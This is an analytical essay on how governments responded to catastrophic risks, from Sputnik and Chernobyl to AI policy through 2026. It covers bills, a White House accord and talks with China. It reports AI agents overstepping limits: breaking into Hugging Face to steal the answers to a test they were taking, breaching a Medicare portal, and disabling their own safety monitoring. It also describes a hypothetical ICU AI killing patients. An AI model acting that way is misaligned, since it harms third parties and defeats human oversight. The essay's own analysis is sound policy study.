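|---|---|---|
| British institute | Voluntary testing | Renamed, still funded |
| American institute | Voluntary testing | Renamed, with a narrower task |
| Biden order | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | In force, but no fines until August 2026 |
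| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plans, shutdown, liability | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California) | Published plans, incident reports | To take effect in January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Published plans, incident reports | To take effect in January 2027 |

Leicht argued in December 2024 that campaigners should have concentrated on building institutions and left binding rules until the dangers were more tangible. He thought premature warnings could damage their credibility, especially the early ones about biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the Senate in 2023 that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack had happened by the end of 2025, but in May of that year Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

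The institutes survived, as Leicht's argument would suggest, but the American one lost part of its purpose within months. He also expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective next time, yet California passed SB 53 within a year. The new law required much less of companies, so its passage is only weak evidence against his prediction.

### Money for safety and money for AI

Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute no new money in its first year. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024) shows that NIST funded it with up to $10 million from its own research budget, which had just fallen from $890 million to $857 million. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, warned that the work would be "very, very tough" without more money, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). The administration requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and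 testing for 2025, but Congress extended the 2024 funding arrangements, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025).

NASA spent about 30 times as much on planetary defence in 2024. Britain's £66 million a year is more than eight times the American sum, though its economy is about an eighth of the size. That is still only about 0.005 per cent of British public spending, whereas the Manhattan Project at its peak took 1 per cent of US federal spending.

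Both governments spent far more on making AI more capable than on making it safe. In his speech, Sunak cited £100 million for the taskforce and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. The 2022 CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for American chip factories, though these make chips for many purposes besides AI. Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024 while keeping the safety institute, then restored much of the money the next year. Some of this spending also helps with safety, since the institute has priority access to the government's computers. Private investment was larger still. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, about 11,000 times the American institute's first budget.

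### Fading attention or stronger competing interests

Americans remained concerned about AI, which counts against waning public attention as a reason for the retreat. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. But most of them may never have been worried mainly about catastrophe. When the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Many politicians also seem never to have accepted the danger. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), a web page accompanying a book that argues for halting AI development, quotes an adviser who said in June 2025 that most of Congress did not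 believe companies were really trying to build superintelligence.

Competition with China and the promise of economic growth explain the timing better. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its own companies by treaty, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its models. They say Britain and the EU retreated mainly because they wanted growth and investment and feared offending Washington. Officials gave similar reasons in public. But rivalry with China cannot fully explain American policy, because in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China more powerful chips than before in return for a share of the revenue.

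The 2024 election also mattered because the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump could do so by signing an order of his own, since Congress had never made Biden's order law.

The retreat might also have been a reasonable correction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contends that so much official concern needs an equally strong argument, and disputes one of the two main arguments, that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power. The Commerce Department's preference for "demonstrable risks" is consistent with such doubts, but officials rarely claimed that anyone had refuted the case for concern. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order with some tasks similar to those in the order it had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

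## Government action on AI risk in 2026

In 2023 the case for acting on AI rested mostly on forecasts, but in 2026 governments also had incidents to respond to. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, escaped from test environments and got into computers belonging to a company and a government. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting rules on its first day, began holding back new models that worried it. But by early December Congress had passed none of the main bills on catastrophic AI risk, and Britain was still working out which powers it needed.

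| Date | Alarm | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Concern that Anthropic's Mythos model would help with cyberattacks | June: American order on voluntary reviews; Commerce Department forces two models offline |
| July | News that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company | Members of Congress introduce bills on shutting down and auditing AI models |
| September | Warnings and a resignation at Anthropic | White House agreement with six companies; US–China dialogue announced |
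| September | Australia learns of a June breach of a Medicare portal | Australian government plans tighter rules |
| October | OpenAI's count of published incidents reaches 19 | British measures, then a critical report from a Commons committee |

### Mythos and the 30-day review

In the spring, officials worried that Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, would help attackers find and exploit flaws in software. Defenders can use the same ability to find the flaws first. But according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), this protects essential services only if somebody can identify and repair the affected systems.

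Under an executive order that President Trump signed in early June, the government asks AI companies to give it up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release, though companies may refuse (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline (Scribner, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026). Mythos later returned in a limited form with extra safeguards. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's order, but it restrained a developer more directly than Biden had.

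At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the government now approves the release of frontier models (the most capable ones), whatever the order calls the process. This is plausible, because a company that has seen the government force a rival's models offline has a strong reason to agree to its requests.

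Approval of this kind is fast and costs almost nothing, but it depends on who is in office. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, August 2026), senators wrote that many questions about the voluntary review remained open. They wanted Congress to write a public, durable process into law so that companies and their customers would know the rules.

### The Hugging Face incident and the September warnings

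In July it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

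On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). They had published most of its substance in early June, in a much longer draft called the Great American AI Act, so the incident cannot explain why they wrote it, though it may explain why they moved so quickly. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. In August one of the co-sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add rules on containing models because of the incident, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

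OpenAI published more cases over the following months. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, before the July bills. Later that month OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation.

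OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training and said it would rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic also reported a pause. No American law required these pauses, and none specifies when a company may resume.

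In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also describes a surge in public attention to the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Toby Ord had given a similar figure for a whole century, so Hubinger's estimate implies about ten times the yearly risk. Hubinger's figure was one person's judgement, and he considered the models of the time low-risk.

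Senators responded quickly but disagreed on what to do. John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a kill switch. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Josh Hawley, another Republican, had a safety bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Stanciuc, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), found no timetable for a vote on any of the three proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

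### The White House accord

The administration preferred an agreement with the industry to regulation. On 29 September Trump published an accord on safety practices signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks, in *AISN #83* (2026), describe its commitments as voluntary. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

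The executive order Trump signed that day did less. Its main purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies and public groups (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

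The accord led to deadlines. In early December the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. The companies also set January deadlines for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by their boards, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Outside auditors could reveal problems that a company would not otherwise report. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over what the auditor finds, and it can leave a voluntary agreement at any time.

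### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They would also let states keep stronger laws, although a year earlier Trump had ordered his officials to sue states over their AI rules.

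| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Proposed | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
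| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Regulator can require them |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would turn the administration's existing practice into law. That would make the approval requirement harder for a later president to drop, and it could give companies clearer grounds to challenge a refusal.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.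 The sponsors also promise civil penalties and a narrow emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Forty-one senators can block most bills, and Trump can veto what passes, so a stronger bill without Republican support may achieve less than a weaker one with it.

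Legislators have also had to define the danger. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. This threshold is far below the five billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe. The low threshold makes the bill easier to apply because investigators could recognise an incident of that size and courts could assess it.

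### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. He worried more that Congress would consider the problem solved after passing a weak law and leave it alone for years. Many other safety advocates criticised the draft.

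Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern about safety. A discussion draft is not enough to establish the company's motives, because a lobbyist who believes nothing stronger will pass may also propose a mild bill. DuPont's motives for accepting limits on CFCs were similarly mixed.

### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), but when candidates discussed it they talked mostly about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, which many people blamed on data centres, and extinction was not a main theme.

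Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Nearly all the local measures on data centres went against the industry, and supporters of the measures complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. These votes show that people will restrict AI when it harms their town, but they are weak evidence that voters want protection from an unlikely catastrophe.

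Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the election and that safety advocates' groups did well. Such records are hard to interpret because a group can improve its score by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, and when there is a large swing towards one party, the result may depend mainly on which party's candidates the group chose. The results may still make politicians less worried about opposing the industry. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though it would still need Trump's signature.

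### Britain, Australia and the EU

On 12 October the British government announced measures that dealt partly with loss of control over AI. The most concrete was the expansion of two pilot projects in which AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computers. Most of the other measures were preparatory. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would explore strengthening a cybersecurity bill already under way, plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, and look at how companies could report near misses.

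Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. British law gave him no general power to enforce that. On 18 November the Commons committee identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including these:

- The AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model before release. It depends on companies' cooperation.
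- Developers have no general duty to report serious incidents or to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.
- The government has no power to halt the deployment of a frontier model.
- Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them.
- Employees who report dangers have too little protection.

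The committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it is not a regulator and needs to keep attracting skilled staff. Among other changes, the committee wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. It also recognised that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could perhaps keep a model off the British market, but could not stop a company from training it in California. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The committee can recommend laws, but only the government has the parliamentary time to pass most of them.

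In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, but nobody told the government until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). By November the government was planning tighter rules. Sweden was also not notified of the Chernobyl accident and had to discover it for itself. A treaty now covers early notification of nuclear accidents, but no similar treaty covers AI incidents.

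The EU entered 2026 with binding duties of the kind that British and American legislators were still proposing. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and the delays the Commission had proposed in 2025 concerned other parts of the law.

### Talks with China

One of the main objections to restraint in the United States is that China would not follow. Scribner describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all developers slowed down, but anyone who slows down alone risks falling behind. In July OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown in risky advances. In Sears's theory, too, international action depends on whether the great powers agree.

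The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at summits in September and November. Very little of what officials reported afterwards was a written commitment.

| Date | What the two sides reportedly agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents | American announcement |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remark, without details |
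| November | AI should remain "always under human control" | Chinese account of the talks |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Remark by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent; absent from the written statements |

Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the journalist Catherine Thorbecke reported the two governments' differing accounts of the November talks in Shenzhen. Voice of America (November 2026) found that no written statement released after those talks mentioned Bessent's military agreement.

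The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far, because each side benefits from warnings about the other's accidents and neither has to limit its own AI. Governments accepted the early notification convention after Chernobyl for much the same reason. An agreement on guardrails would be harder, because each country would want to know whether the other was complying, and software is at least as easy to hide as the laboratories that made inspection unworkable under the Biological Weapons Convention.

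### Does this count as mobilisation?

The American response compares fairly well in speed with the response to Sputnik. Eisenhower proposed NASA six months after the launch, and members of Congress put forward several new bills within five months of the Hugging Face news. The Commerce Department acted even earlier. But Eisenhower also requested $1.26 billion in emergency defence money within about three months. The clearest sum in the American AI safety proposals was $100 million a year for CAISI in the June draft, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

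That sum would be ten times what the American institute had in its first year, but only about a third of what NASA spent on planetary defence in 2024 and less than 0.002 per cent of federal spending. It was also only an authorisation, so, like the 2005 asteroid law, it would leave the funding to later budgets.

| Measure | Status in early December | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American pre-release review | In operation | Voluntary, under heavy pressure |
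| White House accord and auditors | Announced | Voluntary |
| $100 million a year for CAISI | Proposed, not funded | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts | Proposed | None |
| British AI Security Institute | Funded | No power to demand access |
| British measures of 12 October | Announced, many still under study | Little so far |
| Australian rules | Planned | None |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enacted before 2026 | Binding |

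Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But neither the United States nor Britain added a binding national law on catastrophic AI risk during the year. The Super Intelligence Force and a British prime minister's taskforce coordinate existing departments, a much smaller step than creating new agencies like NASA or the Atomic Energy Commission.

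The response therefore falls well short of mobilisation in money, law and institutions. It looks stronger when judged by restraint of the technology, which need not require much spending. The US government forced two commercial models offline, limiting a valuable technology before any catastrophe had occurred. It had not done this under Biden. But it acted case by case, and the same officials could reverse the policy as quickly as they adopted it.

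### Too slow or too hasty

Many people think governments are dangerously late. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They wanted compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He compared AI to social media, where he thinks legislators failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Most of the incidents OpenAI published had happened before legislators knew about them, which supports this view.

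Others doubt that anyone can write good rules yet. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. The institute objected that the framework's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. The auditors whom companies must hire by 31 December face the same problem, as would the independent organisations in two of the three bills. Without an agreed test for loss of control, an auditor may approve a model because the test was too easy, and the approval could make people less careful. Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's draft points to a political danger too, since a weak law passed in a hurry could stop Congress from writing a better one.

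The disagreement is partly about the order in which measures should take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt a model, while most of the other rules would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider 18 months far too long given how fast AI is improving. Evaluators may need much of that time to develop reliable tests, but they will also need staff and money before the rules take effect. The $100 million a year that could help fund this work was still only a proposal.

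## What set off action across the cases

Governments have responded to alarms within a few months, after decades, or not at all. The table compares fourteen responses on the factors that might explain the difference. Months are counted from the listed event to the first large sum of money, binding law or treaty. The atomic bomb had no such event, so its count starts when Roosevelt received Einstein's letter. Expert agreement means agreement about the danger unless the table gives another subject.

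| Case | Believed probability | Event | Rival | Expert agreement | Ready remedy | Cost to powerful interests | Months to major money or law | Built or restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–42 | 10% for a chain reaction | None | Germany | From 1941 | From 1941 | Low | 38 | Built |
| Control of the bomb, 1945–47 | No estimate | Hiroshima | Soviet Union | Yes | Drafted afterwards | Very high | Never | Restraint failed |
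| Sputnik, 1957–58 | No estimate | Satellite launch | Soviet Union | No | Yes | Low | 10 | Built |
| Biological weapons, 1968–72 | No estimate | Sheep deaths in Utah | Soviet Union | On their low military value | Yes | Low | 49 | Restrained |
| Swine flu, 1976 | 2–20% | Fort Dix outbreak | None | Apparent | Yes | Low | About 3 | Built |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No estimate | Partial meltdown | None | Largely | For American plants | Moderate | No treaty | Domestic rules |
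| Ozone layer, 1985–87 | Gradual loss expected | Antarctic hole | None | Not on the hole | Talks under way | Moderate | 28 | Restrained |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Already happened | Explosion | None | Yes | Yes | Low | 5 | Duty to warn |
| Solar storms, 1989–2013 | Under 2% to 12% a decade | Quebec blackout | None | Not on the damage | Yes | Low | About 290 | Duty to prepare |
| Asteroids, 1994–98 | 1 in 250,000 a year | Comet hits Jupiter | None | Yes | Yes | None | 46, for $4 million a year | Built |
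| Pandemic plan, 2021 | About 1% a year | Covid-19 | None | Largely | Drafted afterwards | Low | Never | Not built |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | No agreed estimate | None | Soviet Union | No | Only deep arms cuts | Very high | Never | Neither |
| Large eruptions | 1 in 6 a century | Tonga, 2022 | None | On likelihood | Monitoring | None | Never | Built little |
| AI, 2022–26 | Median 5% within a century | ChatGPT, later incidents | China | No | Few at first | High | 20 in the EU; no US federal law | Mostly light restraint |

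### Probability and expert agreement

Officials' beliefs about a threat's probability explain very little about whether they acted. The table puts the chance of a large asteroid impact at about 1 in 2,500 per century, assuming the 2,000 large objects that astronomers expected in the 1990s. Volcanologists put the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption at 1 in 6 per century, yet asteroids got the larger programme. In many of the cases, nobody gave officials a probability.

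Expert agreement is not a much better guide to when governments act. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole, whereas volcanologists largely agree on how often large eruptions happen but still lack instruments. Agreement may matter more when countries have to act together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players are unsure where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will pay.

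### Is a visible event necessary?

The Manhattan Project followed a secret British report rather than a visible event. The asteroid search followed impacts on another planet, and its first large budget increases came from plans for human spaceflight. Governments can therefore mobilise without first suffering a disaster. A disaster is also not always enough to make them act, since Three Mile Island led to no treaty and Covid-19 led to no long-term American fund.

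Events seem to affect how quickly governments respond. All three responses in the table that took less than a year followed a sudden event that was easy to describe. The amount of harm mattered much less. Sputnik hurt nobody, and the outbreak at Fort Dix killed one recruit.

### What a rival changes

Rivalry gave governments a good reason to build the atomic bomb and to start the post-Sputnik programmes, but it doesn't explain when they acted. Germany was a rival well before the British estimate prompted a response, and the Soviet Union was one well before Sputnik. Governments can also act quickly without a rival, as they did in the swine flu campaign.

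The evidence that rivalry blocks restraint is stronger but not conclusive. Rivalry helped defeat international control of the bomb, and it made deep nuclear cuts unattractive when scientists warned of nuclear winter. The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious exception. The United States had already decided it could do without the weapons, and the Soviet Union signed and cheated. Rivals can apparently agree to ban a weapon if each side either has little use for it or expects to keep it secretly.

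### Plans and losers

Plans drafted before the event did better than plans drafted after it. The IAEA had published its notification guidelines before Chernobyl, and the ozone talks had a date for a protocol before anyone reported the hole. Eisenhower had an education plan before Sputnik. By contrast, the Acheson–Lilienthal report came seven months after Hiroshima, and Biden's science adviser presented the pandemic plan in the second year of Covid-19. Wilkinson and colleagues also report that the United States had a full draft of a Montreal Protocol amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, years before governments were ready to adopt one in 2016.

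A plan does not guarantee action, even after a disaster. The US Congress authorised a volcano warning system in 2019, but the Tonga eruption three years later brought it little money. Crediting earlier plans for later action also risks circularity, because historians can find an earlier proposal for almost any successful policy.

The last factor in the table, cost to powerful interests, distinguishes the successful attempts at restraint from the failed ones fairly well. Limits on CFCs succeeded once the largest American producer could expect to sell the substitutes. Control of the bomb, which failed, would have taken away the weapon both superpowers valued most. The factor explains much less about whether governments build protections, since better volcano monitoring would hurt almost nobody and is still lacking.

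### Five conditions for an agreement

The blog on AI and geopolitics that credits the IAEA with the speed of the Chernobyl conventions reached that view in a wider review of warning shots. It asked when such events lead to international agreements, and proposed five conditions:

- An institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring countries together already exists.
- The cause is clear.
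- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- A workable solution is available.

The review covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, which were chosen because they are well documented, often cited in debates about AI, and followed by different amounts of cooperation. That variation is a strength, but five overlapping conditions could fit four cases in many ways, and the review presents its result as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

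The ozone case fits less well than the review suggests. Negotiators signed the treaty before the cause of the hole was settled, so a clear cause cannot be strictly necessary. According to the review, DuPont also had profitable substitutes ready in time, but DuPont said in 1986 that it needed about five years and a guaranteed market. An existing institution looks like the best-supported condition. Even the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated unusually fast in a new forum, took 14 months, compared with five for the Chernobyl conventions.

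According to the review, almost every condition is likely to be hard to meet for AI. No organisation combines the expertise and diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986. If an AI system crashed a financial market, investigators might have to decide whether to blame the model, the company using it or an attacker.

### Chatham House on crises

In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions, and that it may take a crisis to make them possible. They don't want a crisis, but they want governments to have draft agreements and emergency procedures ready for one.

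Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises, chosen because they differed in scale and in the responses to them. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, American mortgage lending collapsed and banks failed in many countries at once. Finance ministries and central banks used emergency powers, and governments then agreed on stricter capital rules and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the whole system. Wilkinson and colleagues say the response was fast because every major economy suffered, experts understood how the panic spread, the main institutions already existed, and a few officials could act without long negotiations. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules.

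WannaCry was malicious software that locked files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for acting. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying which targets states consider off limits, but UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015, so WannaCry can at most have strengthened them.

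Covid-19 had the scale and urgency to force cooperation, but governments disputed its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. A comparison of the three cases suggests that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, and it falls in a field with trusted experts and existing ways to coordinate.

Because all three cases are crises, they can show why some crises lead to more action than others, but not that governments need a crisis to act. The ozone talks and the Biological Weapons Convention both made considerable progress without a disaster of the kind they were meant to prevent. Equal harm across countries also looks less important than the paper suggests, since Chernobyl did far more damage in the Soviet Union and Europe than in the United States, yet all of them accepted the conventions.

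### The dispute over AI warning shots

Many people who work on AI policy expect an incident to prompt governments to act. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some security experts had been waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI" that would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act. The Three Mile Island accident changed American rules but led to no treaty, so it is a weaker precedent than the comparison suggests.

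Sceptics argued that AI warning shots would probably change little before there was much evidence to test this on. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) was written several weeks before ChatGPT came out. A common worry is that nobody will agree on what happened. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals blame power cuts and faulty software, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. Gwern, quoted in the discussion of that essay, thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular, because nothing terrible happens in one and anyone who already doubts the danger can call it a minor bug.

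Even a clear disaster might lead people to the wrong conclusion. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Companies could blame the terrorist and say they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that investigators might never connect such a pandemic to AI, since the origins of Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza are still unresolved. It also expects attacks on power or water systems to increase demand for AI that can defend them.

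A third position is that governments can mobilise without a disaster. *Warning shots*, from the newsletter *The Real AI*, argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Its main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. But the American government responded by building the bomb. If leaders come to fear AI in the same way, they may try to build it first.

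Past cases support both sides. Chernobyl, the ozone hole, the financial crisis and South Korea's response to MERS support the view that an incident helps, while Covid-19 supports the sceptics' view. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that even the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though it adds in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them.

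The Sputnik case also supports the sceptics. It is probably the closest parallel to AI, because it involved both a rival and a technology that governments wanted. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes Sputnik as the warning shot that set off the space race. The alarm led the United States to build more rockets.

### What happened in 2026

The Hugging Face incident was a fair test of some of these predictions. According to Kahn and Forlini, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, so the cause was clear within a week. Common Dreams quoted specialists who stressed that no person had misused the models. But identifying the cause this quickly depended on OpenAI's admission, whereas the Australian government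 did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months.

As the sceptics predicted, people drew conflicting lessons from the break-in, using it to argue both for limiting AI and for building more of it. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) treated it as proof that AI systems can cause harm against their operators' wishes. A commentary in Lawfare observed that OpenAI's apology also advertised its models' capabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted fewer restrictions on models, because American ones had refused to help analyse the attack and his company had to use a Chinese one. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded that the United States should support open models that could compete with China's.

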